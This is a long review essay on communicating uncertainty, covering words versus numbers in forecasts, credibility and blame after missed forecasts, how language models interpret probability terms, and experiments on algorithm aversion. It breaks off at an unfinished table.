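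A guide to probability terms won't prevent misunderstanding if writers don't use the terms. Friedman, Baker and colleagues note that the 2017 American intelligence report on Russian interference in the 2016 election included a guide to fourteen such terms. The report's key judgments used none of them, and expressed "high confidence" or "moderate confidence" instead.

### How numbers change decisions and estimates

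Critics of numerical forecasts worry that numbers make guesses look scientific and so encourage reckless decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in experiments with 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online. In the first experiment, participants read about proposals such as a hostage rescue or a drone strike. Some saw the chances in words and others in percentages. Everyone used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting for more information.

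People were more cautious when they saw probabilities as numbers rather than words, though not in every group. Online participants who saw percentages supported action 0.45 points less on average. Among 199 officials who read only about the hostage rescue, average support for action fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among another 208 officials, who each read three scenarios, support for action fell by only 0.10 points overall, which was not statistically significant.

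Some of this caution may come from how the researchers translated words into numbers. They replaced each term with the midpoint of its official range, so "likely" became 65% and "unlikely" would have become about 35%. Wark's analysts most often read those words as 70% and 20%. In the hostage scenario, "likely" described the chance that the hostages were in the building and "unlikely" the chance of harming civilians, so people who saw the numbers may have read a less favourable forecast as well as a clearer one. The experiment also can't show that caution was the better choice, since it is sometimes right to act on incomplete information.

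In the second experiment, participants made their own estimates on 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven fixed probability terms. To compare the two groups, the researchers converted each term into the average percentage that people had given for it on that question. Brier scores were worse with numbers, by 14% among officials and 11% among online participants. When the conversion was instead based on how people ordinarily read the terms, the gaps shrank to 6% and 4%.

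Officials who used percentages were less accurate because they were too certain. Their estimates were an average of 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who used words. Someone who is almost sure might write "95%", whereas "very likely" can cover chances as low as 80%. The problem was concentrated among the weakest performers, and in the more accurate half of each sample there was no reliable difference between words and numbers.

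This result is compatible with the tournament study because the two measured different things. The tournament study used rounding to measure how much information people lose when they discard a number a forecaster has already given, and the experiment tested how asking for a number changes the estimate. Many of the tournament's forecasters had also received an hour of training, which Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser suggest could correct the overconfidence they found.

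### The case for words

Kent wanted analysts to use a few terms with agreed odds. He reserved "possible", with no odds attached, for important events whose likelihood analysts couldn't estimate from the evidence, hoping that readers would make contingency plans. He therefore opposed phrases such as "serious possibility", which imply odds without stating them. He called the colleagues who resisted his scheme "poets". They replied that many readers are poets too, and will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the words.

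*Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how American analysts worded a 2007 estimate about Iraq. They used "may be" and "suggest" when information was too sketchy to judge likelihood, and "we cannot rule out" for an unlikely event whose consequences made it worth mentioning. They explained that exact numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend".

A bare percentage leaves out the strength of the evidence. An advisor might give a 50% chance both to a coin landing heads and to a candidate winning an election in an unfamiliar country, though the first estimate is solid and the second mostly reflects ignorance. But an advisor can report both the probability and the strength of the evidence, for instance by saying "about 50%, on very thin evidence". A word that signals both weak evidence and serious consequences can also mislead. In 2005, most public health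 experts put the chance that bird flu would begin spreading efficiently between people within three years at about 10%. Technology experts surveyed at the same time gave higher figures, and *Issues in Science and Technology* suggests that they had mistaken the health experts' concern for a high probability.

Numbers can confuse decision makers too. In 2011, President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan, and their answers ranged from about 30% to 95%. Friedman reports that Obama found the discussion confusing. Kent's board had disagreed almost as widely sixty years earlier, but its wording hid the disagreement.

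### How language models use probability words

The language models behind AI chatbots learned these words from human writing and interpret them roughly as people do on average. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put numbers on eleven expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but gave most of them somewhat higher numbers. If models also use "unlikely" for higher chances than their readers infer, they will understate risks.

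The models and people differed most on "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. But the size of the error depends on which study of people the models are compared with, because those studies disagree. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reports an average of 42% for the word, with readings from 17% to 89%. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) uses a set of human readings that puts it at 60%, which would make the models' figure too low.

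Context can also distort how models read these phrases. Petridis and colleagues cite research by Belem and colleagues in which models read the same phrase as a higher probability when it accompanied a statement they treated as true. People showed a much weaker form of the same bias. A model summarising a cautious report could therefore misjudge how cautious the report was.

A model that assigns sensible numbers to probability words may not use those words sensibly about its own answers. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) prompted models to answer questions and express their uncertainty in words. They converted the words into numbers using a table of 115 expressions compiled from human ratings, then checked whether the answers that sounded surer were more often right. They were in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o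 on school mathematics problems, where its wording was a worse guide than chance. The test measures only whether the words rank answers correctly, so a model could pass it and still sound far too sure throughout.

Duan and colleagues then built a separate table for each model, giving each of its words a value based on how often answers containing that word were correct. With these values, the words predicted errors about as well as methods that make a model answer the same question several times. A developer could use such a table to convert a model's "likely" into a percentage before showing it to users. Otherwise, users will read the word in its ordinary sense.

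There is less evidence on whether users interpret a model's probability words correctly. Petridis and colleagues describe work by Steyvers and colleagues in which people consistently overestimated how accurate a model's answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate, so users may largely discount a hedge in a long, fluent answer.

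## Whether numbers or words draw more blame after a miss

Many forecasters believe that a wrong forecast draws more blame when it is stated as a number than when it is stated in words. The reasoning, according to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, is that pundits who say something "may" or "could" happen can claim credit if it does and avoid blame if it doesn't. A CIA officer who reviewed Friedman's *War and Chance* under a pen name wrote that analysts might never admit aloud that they fear being blamed for precise numbers.

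Friedman distinguishes between avoiding deserved criticism and avoiding unfair criticism. The second motive isn't purely selfish, because analysts who unfairly lose their colleagues' trust become less effective at their jobs. After speaking with hundreds of practitioners, he doubts that many of them are vague just to escape deserved blame.

Vague words differ in whether they can turn out wrong. A forecast that aliens "may" attack tomorrow doesn't lean either way, so it can't be wrong. "Unlikely" is also vague, but it leans against the event, so people notice the miss if the event happens. Experimenters have mostly tested words that lean one way, and have found that they can draw more blame than a number does.

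### When an unlikely event happens

*When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2018) reports three online experiments on forecasts of natural disasters. In the first, 291 people read about an erupting volcano. A volcanologist described the chance of lava flowing 3.5 kilometres in one of four ways: "unlikely", "20% likelihood", "unlikely (20% likelihood)" or "20% likelihood (unlikely)". Participants rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness from 1 to 5, then rated both again after learning that the lava had flowed further than 3.5 kilometres. The researchers averaged the knowledge and trustworthiness ratings into a credibility score and measured how much it fell.

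After the miss, every volcanologist lost credibility, but the one who had said "20%" lost the least and the one who had said "unlikely" lost the most. The wording accounted for about 8% of the otherwise unexplained variation in how far credibility fell, and about 22% of the variation in how correct the forecast seemed. Before participants knew the outcome, the wording had made no robust difference to credibility. A second sample of 300 people gave the same results.

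The volcanologist who added a number after the word, saying "unlikely (20% likelihood)", still lost significantly more credibility than the one who gave only the number. Putting the number first worked better, at least in that participants found "20% likelihood (unlikely)" more correct than "unlikely" alone.

The second experiment had 243 participants and concerned a flood or a forest fire. A geologist said the water or fire was "unlikely" to travel a certain distance, or put the chance at 20% or at 10–30%. The geologist again lost the most credibility when using the word, and the single number and the range did not differ significantly. In the third experiment, 246 people saw 20%, 15–25% or 10–30%, and the width of the range made no reliable difference either. Jenkins and colleagues had expected the geologist to keep more credibility with a range, reasoning that a single number looks falsely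 precise for something as unpredictable as a fire.

The volcanologists who gave a 20% chance that lava would reach a town were also giving an 80% chance that it wouldn't. They were therefore fairly confident, and wrong, yet they fared better than those who expressed the same view in a word. *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, a 2017 paper by the same three researchers, found this advantage only for low-probability forecasts. When a "likely" event failed to happen, forecasters who had used numbers kept no more credibility than those who had used words. The assistant in the shipping example made this second kind of error.

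The experiments found no effect of wording on what people said they would do. After learning about the lava, participants in the first experiment imagined receiving the same forecast two years later and said whether the nearby capital should evacuate. In the other two experiments, they said how much they would pay for home insurance. People became willing to pay more after a disaster, but by about the same amount whichever wording they had read. These questions are weak tests of reliance. Participants had nothing to lose by evacuating an imaginary city, and many explained that it was better to be safe than sorry. Reading about lava overrunning the area also gave them a reason to evacuate that was unrelated to the volcanologist's credibility.

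### When the forecast succeeds

Mandel cited these experiments as a reason to doubt that vague words protect intelligence agencies from blame. But every forecast in them failed, which left two possible explanations for the results. People might prefer numbers in general, or saying "unlikely" before an event that happens might be especially damaging. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) then tested the two explanations by including forecasts that succeeded.

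In the first experiment, 258 American and Canadian adults imagined consulting a financial advisor. The advisor said either that a company's stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to increase substantially over the next year, or that it had "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance" of doing so. Participants imagined following the forecast, investing after a high one and staying out after a low one. The stock then rose or fell substantially, leaving them much richer or much poorer than they would otherwise have been. They rated the forecast's accuracy, how much credit or blame the advisor deserved, and how far they would trust the advisor in future. The researchers combined these ratings into a credibility score. The second experiment repeated this with 601 people and changed the percentages to 25% and 75%.

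| Forecast that the stock would rise | What the stock did | More credible wording, Experiment 1 | More credible wording, Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely", or 20–25% | Rose (a miss) | Number (*d* = 0.96) | Number (*d* = 0.80) |
| "Unlikely", or 20–25% | Fell (a success) | Word (*d* = 0.80) | Word (*d* = 0.46) |
| "Likely", or 70–75% | Fell (a miss) | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
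| "Likely", or 70–75% | Rose (a success) | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

The effect size *d* is the gap between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.96 means that a random person who read the number has about a 75% chance of rating the advisor higher than a random person who read the word. For a *d* of 0.46, the chance is about 63%.

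A general preference for numbers can't explain these results, because after a successful low forecast people preferred the advisor who had used a word instead of a number. In Experiment 1, the outcome had a large effect on credibility for every kind of forecast except the low number. An advisor who gave the stock "about a 20% chance" of rising gained little credibility when it fell and lost little when it rose. A low number therefore seems to work as a hedge. The advisor suggests that the event is unlikely but acknowledges that it might happen, and people give some credit for that.

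The results for high forecasts are the most relevant to confidently wrong advisors, but they are less settled than the table suggests. Each group in Experiment 2 had about 75 people, so a comparison between two groups would miss a true difference of 0.46 about one time in five. A rough calculation from the reported statistics suggests that the pattern found at 25% in that experiment was also present at 75%, but only a little over a third as strong. Experiment 1 showed no sign of it at 70%. Numbers may help slightly after a high forecast fails, but there is no good evidence that they either help or hurt.

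Participants also missed a profit when a low forecast failed, but lost money they had invested when a high one did. People may react differently to these losses, so differences in results between low and high forecasts don't necessarily come from the probabilities.

### How a phrase points towards an outcome

Collins and Mandel explain their results by directionality, which is whether a phrase draws attention to an event happening or to it not happening. The explanation has four steps:

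1. The advisor's wording directs the listener's attention. "Unlikely to rise" makes people think about the stock not rising. "A 20% chance of rising" also implies that it probably won't, but makes people think about it rising, or at least leaves them unsure which outcome to focus on.
2. The listener infers a recommendation. "Unlikely" suggests not buying, even though the advisor hasn't said so. "A 20% chance" gives a less clear signal, and might even sound encouraging if most stocks do worse.
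3. The outcome then agrees or disagrees with that recommendation.
4. The listener judges the advisor by the agreement. "Unlikely" therefore does worse than "20%" if the stock rises and better if it falls.

When the stated probability is high, "likely" and "a 70% chance" both point towards the stock rising and suggest buying, so they should do equally well or badly.

If this is right, the direction of a statement, rather than the number in it, protects an advisor from blame. Suppose the firm's assistant says there is "a 20% chance that the parts will be late", and they are late. The firm would judge it less harshly than if it had said that they were "unlikely to be late". But the assistant could have expressed the same belief as "an 80% chance that the parts will be on time", which points towards the outcome that didn't occur. Directionality predicts that this wording would draw no less blame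 than "likely to be on time". None of these experiments compared the two ways of stating the same probability.

Experiment 2 tested the second step. Before learning the outcome, people were asked how clearly the forecast conveyed a probability and how clearly it conveyed a recommendation. For low forecasts, the word conveyed the recommendation more clearly than the number did (*d* = 0.64). One sentence in the paper's results reverses this, but the discussion and the other figures agree on the direction. For high forecasts, there was no difference. Directionality predicts both results.

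The researchers also report a correlation that is weaker evidence than it looks. They multiplied each person's rating of the recommendation's clarity by 1 if the forecast had succeeded and by −1 if it had failed. They take the product's correlation of 0.60 with credibility as strong support, but the product depends heavily on whether the forecast succeeded. Judging from the average ratings, success alone would have a correlation of about 0.55 with credibility, so clarity adds only a little over the whole sample. The reversal between failed and successful low forecasts is much better evidence.

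Collins and Mandel also conclude that people judge advisors by whether the implied recommendation worked out, and hardly at all by how far the stated probability was from the outcome. Their design can't fully support this because, among people who read numbers, every failed forecast was 75 percentage points from the outcome and every successful one was 25 points away. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether people judge a failed 90% forecast more harshly than a failed 60% forecast.

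### Other explanations for the harsh treatment of "unlikely"

People may take "unlikely" to mean a chance lower than 20%. Jenkins and colleagues describe studies in which participants saw a chart of possible outcomes and completed sentences such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance greater than any on the chart, as if "unlikely" meant "never". An advisor whose "unlikely" sounds like 0% will seem more wrong when the event happens and more right when it doesn't, as directionality also predicts. This tendency almost disappears when a number comes before the word, but persists when the number comes after it. That fits the volcano experiment, where "unlikely (20% likelihood)" did worse than the number alone.

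Collins and Mandel tried to rule this out by asking participants to translate the words into numbers. Participants put "unlikely" at 48% on average, far above the 25% the researchers had matched it with, so they didn't seem to be reading it as an extreme claim. But 48% is strangely high, since most of the intelligence analysts in Wark's survey read the word as close to 20%. The answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27 points, and the researchers say they are unsure why the average was so high. Some participants may have given the chance that the stock would *not* rise. If so, we can learn little from the test about how they understood the word.

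Participants may also have reinterpreted the word after they learned what the stock had done, as Lehner and colleagues expect forecasters to do with their own words. Their translations would have missed this because they gave them before they learned the outcome. To test this, researchers would need to ask some people what the word meant before they learned the outcome and others afterwards.

The word "chance" may also matter, because the numerical forecasts included it and the verbal ones didn't. A reviewer of the stock study suggested that "chance" sounds optimistic. If so, the comparison isn't purely between words and numbers. Collins and Mandel disagree and propose testing how people read "an unlikely chance".

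Jenkins and Harris (2020), in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, tested directionality more directly by comparing words with other words. In an experiment with 436 people, an expert forecast how far a flood would spread, and the less probable outcome always followed. The researchers chose pairs of phrases that people read as similar probabilities but that point in opposite directions:

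| Phrase | Average reading | Draws attention to | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Doubtful" | 25% | The flood stopping short | The flood reached the distance |
| "Small chance" | 30.5% | The flood reaching the distance | The flood reached the distance |
| "Good chance" | 80% | The flood reaching the distance | The flood stopped short |
| "Not entirely definite" | 70% | The flood stopping short | The flood stopped short |

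As Jenkins and Harris predicted, people were more surprised when the phrase had pointed away from the outcome, and they rated the forecast as less correct at both levels of probability. At the high level, experts also lost more credibility for saying "good chance" than "not entirely definite", but at the low level they lost no more for "doubtful" than for "small chance". Jenkins and Harris suggest that "small chance" is too ambiguous in direction to protect the expert much.

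This is a problem for directionality, because it was supposed to explain why "unlikely" loses more credibility than "20%", and that finding comes from the low probability level. The theory explains why a forecast seems incorrect better than it explains why the forecaster loses credibility. Even the result at the high probability level has a second possible cause. People took "good chance" to mean 80% and "not entirely definite" to mean 70%, so when the flood stopped short, the "good chance" forecast was less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.64 against 0.49.

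The result does support a narrow version of the common belief. When an event that an expert thought would probably happen didn't, the expert was judged less harshly for having called it "not entirely definite" than for having called it a "good chance". The hedge protected the expert because it drew attention to the possibility that the event wouldn't happen. "Unlikely" is just as vague, but it also draws attention to the event not happening, so it doesn't protect the expert when the event happens.

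### What happens over many forecasts

A forecaster has to choose between words and numbers before knowing the outcome, so the choice has to be judged over both misses and successes. If the forecaster is calibrated, a hundred forecasts like those in Experiment 2, each giving a 25% chance, would include about 25 misses and 75 successes. Numbers would have an advantage of 0.80 on each miss, or 20 in total, and words would have an advantage of 0.46 on each success, or about 35 in total. The same calculation with the first experiment's figures, at 20%, gives about 19 for numbers and 64 for words.

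If listeners noticed every outcome, calibrated advisors who cared only about credibility should say "unlikely". However, people are more likely to remember an "unlikely" flood that ruined the house than all the years when no flood came. If listeners noticed every miss but fewer than 58% of the successes, advisors who used numbers would seem more credible overall, according to the second experiment's figures. By the first experiment's figures, listeners would have to notice fewer than about 30% of the successes. Adding up ratings of single forecasts is a crude way to predict a reputation, but it shows that Jenkins and colleagues' recommendation to use numbers for unlikely events depends on misses attracting most of the attention, which is plausible for floods and eruptions.

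Collins and Mandel recommend numbers for a different reason. They want experts to give probabilities as numbers and to give advice separately, as explicit recommendations with reasons. A word like "unlikely" conveys both a probability and advice, which lets the expert deny having recommended anything. An advisor whose client missed a profit could say that "unlikely to rise" isn't the same as "don't buy". The low ratings for such advisors suggest that clients might not accept this defense, though no advisor in the experiments tried it.

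### Whether blame follows credibility

All of this evidence concerns credibility. Jenkins and colleagues didn't ask about blame. Collins and Mandel did, with the question "How much blame does the advisor deserve for your worsened financial position", but they averaged the answer with ratings of accuracy and trust. Where the forecast had succeeded, they asked about credit instead. They justify combining the three ratings because they were correlated. But they calculated this across successes and failures together, and a success raises all three. The ratings could therefore correlate strongly overall even if, among failed forecasts, the wording changed how accurate the advisor seemed but not how much people blamed it.

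Jenkins and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic that measured blame for forecasts of a terrorist attack. When events went against the forecast, people blamed the forecaster less, and found them more credible, if they had given a range of probabilities rather than a single percentage. This partly supports the common belief because the more precise forecaster got more blame, but both forecasters used numbers. In the flood and fire experiments, people did not find forecasters who gave ranges more credible. The results may differ because the events were different, or because people can blame one forecaster more than another even when they regard both equally.

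Friedman reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He uses experiments and a historical review of intelligence failures to suggest that the conventional view "may actually have the matter exactly backward", because vague forecasts let critics make a judgment look worse than it was. A critic can pick the least flattering reading of "unlikely" after the event, whereas a forecaster who wrote "20%" can at least point to the number. The CIA reviewer's conclusion from the same chapter is more moderate. He or she finds that failing to deal seriously with uncertainty draws blame as often as being specific does, which would make numbers about as risky as words.

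The credibility experiments fit Friedman's argument in the case that concerns him most, when something analysts called unlikely happens. Participants had nothing to gain from making the volcanologist look bad, yet they judged the vague word more harshly than the number. A political opponent would have more reason to choose an unfavourable reading. But Friedman's argument applies equally to "likely", which a critic could claim meant 95%, and the experiments found no reliable penalty for using that word.

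### Forecasts that nobody has compared

The advisors in these experiments were all human experts: a volcanologist, a geologist, an expert on floods and a financial advisor. Each participant read one short story and judged one forecast, so the results reflect first impressions, not experience with an advisor. Collins and Mandel suggest having people choose repeatedly between an advisor who uses words and one who uses numbers, while the researchers control how often each is wrong. That would measure reliance and show whether the advantage numbers have after one miss lasts over many forecasts.

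In the stock experiments, participants also had to imagine that they had followed the forecast. Real clients decide for themselves, and the wording can affect their decision. Friedman and colleagues found that officials became more cautious about a hostage rescue after reading percentages. A more cautious client may lose less after a miss and so have less to blame anyone for. Because the experiments fixed the decision in advance, they could not test whether numbers reduce blame in this way.

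Participants in the disaster experiments were unusually good with numbers. In the volcano study, even the "low numeracy" group included people who had answered eight out of ten questions correctly. In the third experiment, where every forecast was a number, the geologist lost more credibility after the miss among the less numerate half. Jenkins and colleagues warn against relying on that result until someone repeats it with a more varied sample, but it suggests that percentages may protect a forecaster's credibility less among the general public.

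The largest gap in these studies is that none compared a failed "95%" with "may" or "could", which is the comparison the common belief is about. The highest single number tested was 75%, and the words compared with it, "likely" and "unlikely", both lean clearly one way. Some indirect evidence suggests that an advisor would lose little by being open about doubt. Undark's interview *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) reports that explaining uncertainty doesn't appear to harm trust. In it, the researcher Charlotte Dries says her team began studying how scientists communicate uncertainty after seeing people grow irritated during the pandemic, when experts over-claimed and then had to change their guidance. But a scientist who explains what is uncertain and why gives people far more information than one who says only that something "may" happen. A bare "may" can't be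 wrong, so it might escape blame, or it might anger people who needed an answer.

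## Whether people forgive machines less than humans for the same error

The experiments on words and numbers used human experts, so they can't show whether an AI advisor would lose more or less trust than a human after the same error. The best-known research on the question suggests that it would lose more. This research is on algorithm aversion, the tendency to choose a human over a better-performing algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err. However, it measures confidence and reliance rather than blame, and most of it concerns simple statistical models that gave single-figure forecasts with no indication of certainty.

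### The 2015 experiments

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies with 2,367 people. In Study 1, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. During a practice round of 15 students, some people saw how the model's forecasts turned out, some made forecasts and saw how their own turned out, some saw both, and a fourth group skipped the round. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

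In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both sets of results, and the researchers varied the payment rule. People were less likely to bet on the model when a forecast within 20 percentiles was enough to earn the dollar, apparently because the easier target made them more confident in themselves. Studies 3a and 3b used the four groups again but asked people to rank American states by number of departing airline passengers. Study 4, which comes closest to a choice between two advisors, repeated Study 1 except that people bet on either the model or an earlier participant.

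*Algorithm Aversion* reports that people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it in all four studies that tested this effect. According to Kluver's review, also titled *Algorithm Aversion*, roughly 60–70% of people who hadn't seen the model's forecasts chose the model, compared with 20–40% of those who had. Seeing the human's results didn't significantly reduce betting on the human. The model was more accurate than the human, and 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better on average. Even those people bet on the model less often than people who had never seen it perform in Studies 1, 3b and 4, though the difference was not significant in Study 3a.

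Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. The last two columns below show how much lower the ratings were among people who had seen that forecaster's results than among people who hadn't. Errors are in percentiles for Studies 1 and 4 and in ranks for the other studies.

| Study | Human forecaster | Model's average error | Human's average error | Lost confidence in model | Lost confidence in human |
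|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The participant | 23.1 | 26.7 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 3a | The participant | 4.3 | 8.5 | 0.17 | None |
| 3b | The participant | 4.4 | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 4 | Someone else | 23.1 | 26.7 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

The loss of confidence in the model was significant every time, but the loss of confidence in the human was significant only in Study 4, where the human was a stranger. Some of the leniency in the other studies was therefore probably leniency towards oneself. But even in Study 4, confidence in the model fell more than twice as much as confidence in the human.

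### Whether people apply a double standard

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake. The model's mistakes were in fact smaller, which makes the harsh treatment more striking, but people had also expected more of the model. In Study 3b, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model actually got 6 right, and people got 2. People who had seen only the model's results expected it to get 15 right, and people who had seen only their own expected to get 8. Both estimates were about half those of people who had seen no results.

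By this measure, people learned as much from their own errors as from the model's, but they had started with higher expectations of the model. People who had seen no results expected it to lead by about 14 states, while those who had seen both sets of results expected it to lead by 7. A lead of 7 is still a good reason to bet on the model. In Study 1, people who had seen both thought the model came within 5 percentiles 37% of the time and they themselves 32% of the time, yet most still bet on themselves. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the two forecasters chose the human. Algorithm aversion may therefore combine a reasonable correction of overly high expectations with a costly habit of favouring the human when the two seem close.

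*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports experiments in which people chose between an AI and a human forecaster after learning about earlier errors. Participants did not abandon the AI when both had made the same error, but they did when its error was larger than they would have expected from a human. On this account, people compare the forecasters' competence sensibly, and someone who has seen only the machine's errors has to guess how a human would have done.

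That explanation doesn't fit Study 3b well. People who had seen no results expected the model to be off by about 5 ranks and themselves by about 8. The model was off by only about 4, but people who saw its results were less willing to bet on it. They may have been disappointed by how rarely it was exactly right.

### Perfection, learning and control

The 2015 results count against one proposed cause of algorithm aversion, the belief that humans can be perfect and machines can't. In every group, participants thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. Even among people in Study 3b who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect, 63% of those who hadn't seen its results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

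Dietvorst and Bharti later proposed that people will accept a larger average error in return for a better chance of a near-perfect forecast. As Chicago Booth describes their experiments, this is because people feel the difference between an exact forecast and one that is off by 2 more strongly than the difference between being off by 10 and off by 12. Suppose one forecaster is always off by 10, while another is exactly right half the time and off by 22 the other half. The second has the larger average error, 11 against 10. But if the pain of an error grows with its square root, the second causes less pain on average, 2.3 against 3.2. If errors are squared, as in the Brier score, the average is 242 for the second forecaster and 100 for the first.

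In some of these experiments, people were more likely to choose their own forecasts when the task was more uncertain. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect. Participants in 2015 believed the opposite, so this belief may depend on the task.

If people judged errors in probabilities the way Dietvorst and Bharti suggest they judge errors in quantities, they would favour overconfident advisors. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening. An advisor who says 100% is exactly right three times in five. If each error is scored by its square root, that advisor averages 0.40 and one who honestly says 60% averages 0.69, where lower is better. The Brier score, which squares each error, reverses the order, with 0.40 for the overconfident advisor and 0.24 for the honest one. This is an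 extension of Dietvorst and Bharti's idea, and people may not treat the two kinds of error alike.

A second proposed cause is the belief that machines don't learn. In Studies 2 to 4, participants compared the two forecasters on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). They rated the human better at learning from mistakes (averages between 3.67 and 3.91) and at improving with practice, and the model better at avoiding obvious mistakes. In WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo explains how this belief could produce a double standard. If an algorithm follows a fixed rule, an error suggests that the rule is bad and will fail again. A person's error has more possible explanations, and the person may do better next time.

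Some of the harsher treatment would be reasonable if humans learn from their mistakes better than the model does, but the researchers measured whether people believed this without trying to change the belief, so they can't show that it caused anyone to abandon the model. An ability to learn was also of little use in these studies, because people got no feedback during the ten paid forecasts in Study 1 and made only one paid forecast in Studies 3a and 3b. Lombrozo questions the word "aversion", since people can prefer a human forecast without disliking algorithms. They may think that a human judge has useful background knowledge that the model lacks.

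The explanation with the best experimental support is that people want control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) told 288 people that a model's predictions of students' test results were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Three of the four groups then chose between the model's forecasts and their own. According to an earlier draft of the paper, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

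People were more willing to use a model when they had even a little control over its forecasts. In another study, with 816 participants, 47% chose a model they couldn't adjust. The share was 71% when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5, and 68% when it was 2. Those who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by only 5 on average. The adjustments did little harm, and people who were allowed to make them produced more accurate forecasts overall because more of them used the model.

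People made these choices before they had seen the model err in the task. In a further study, 818 people made ten forecasts by a method the researchers assigned, then learned their average error. Those who had to accept the model's forecasts became less satisfied with the method after learning this, but those who could adjust the forecasts did not, although their results were no better. For the next ten forecasts, 30% of the people who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts chose to rely on it completely, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to.

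People who adjust a forecast are partly responsible for the result, so they may have been forgiving themselves as much as the model. Their greater willingness to rely on the model alone is better evidence that they had a higher opinion of it. A supplementary study found that people also prefer to use another person's forecasts when they can modify them, so the wish for control can't by itself explain why people would treat machines and humans differently.

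### When people prefer algorithms

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often follow an algorithm more readily than a human. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their estimate. Everyone in an experiment got the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Like Sah and colleagues, the researchers measured the weight of advice, which is how far participants moved towards the advice they received.

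| What people estimated | Weight on human advice | Weight on algorithmic advice |
|---|---|---|
| A person's weight from a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| A song's place in the charts | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How someone would rate a possible date | 0.26 | 0.38 |

In these three experiments, the "algorithm" was an average of other people's guesses, so the researchers could truthfully describe the same number as advice from an algorithm or from people. When 119 researchers predicted the results of the dating experiment, they wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

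Logg and colleagues' participants had never seen the algorithm make a mistake, which explains most of the apparent conflict with the 2015 studies. Their third experiment reused the airline task from Study 3a, without showing any results beforehand. In it, 88% of people chose to have their bonus depend on the model's forecast rather than another participant's, and 66% chose the model's forecast over their own. The second figure is within the range Kluver gives for people in the 2015 studies who hadn't seen the model perform. The findings therefore agree on how people treat an algorithm before it errs, but Logg and colleagues didn't test what happens afterwards.

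The gap between 88% and 66% shows that it also matters whom the algorithm is compared with. Many people who rate an algorithm above other humans still rate themselves highly, and three of the four 2015 studies that varied what people saw asked them to choose between the model and themselves. But people's confidence in themselves can't explain the whole effect of seeing errors, because Study 4 found that effect when the alternative to the model was a stranger.

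Studies also differ in whether people can combine an algorithm's estimate with their own or must choose between them. Someone who moves 45% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate is using its advice heavily, but is still closer to their original guess and might well choose it if forced to bet on one or the other. A forced choice can therefore make people look more hostile to algorithms.

Algorithm appreciation also depends on who receives the advice. In the fourth experiment, 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, while 301 members of the public gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals' forecasts were less accurate as a result. Seeing errors doesn't always turn people away from a machine. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people kept agreeing more with a computer than with a human after seeing the computer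 err.

Neither set of experiments used anything like a current AI chatbot, which can explain its answer, respond to objections and express doubt. These abilities could weaken some causes of algorithm aversion, for example by giving users some control over an answer they can challenge. Dietvorst suggests that people may expect a machine-learning system to become nearly perfect because it can improve, even if its record is the same as a fixed algorithm's. According to Chicago Booth, he hasn't tested this idea. The same expectation could make later errors more disappointing.

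### An AI that catches a human's mistake

In a more recent experiment, a human advisor made the mistake and an AI sometimes caught it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people play students planning a course schedule with the advisor. In half the versions, the student picked an invalid course and the advisor missed it at first. The advisor then found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or received an automatic warning from the assistant. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

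Although the error did no lasting harm, it reduced trust in the advisor on every measure. It also made people less willing to use the advisor again, as these average ratings out of 7 show:

| Who caught the error | Willingness to return, no error | Willingness to return, error |
|---|---|---|
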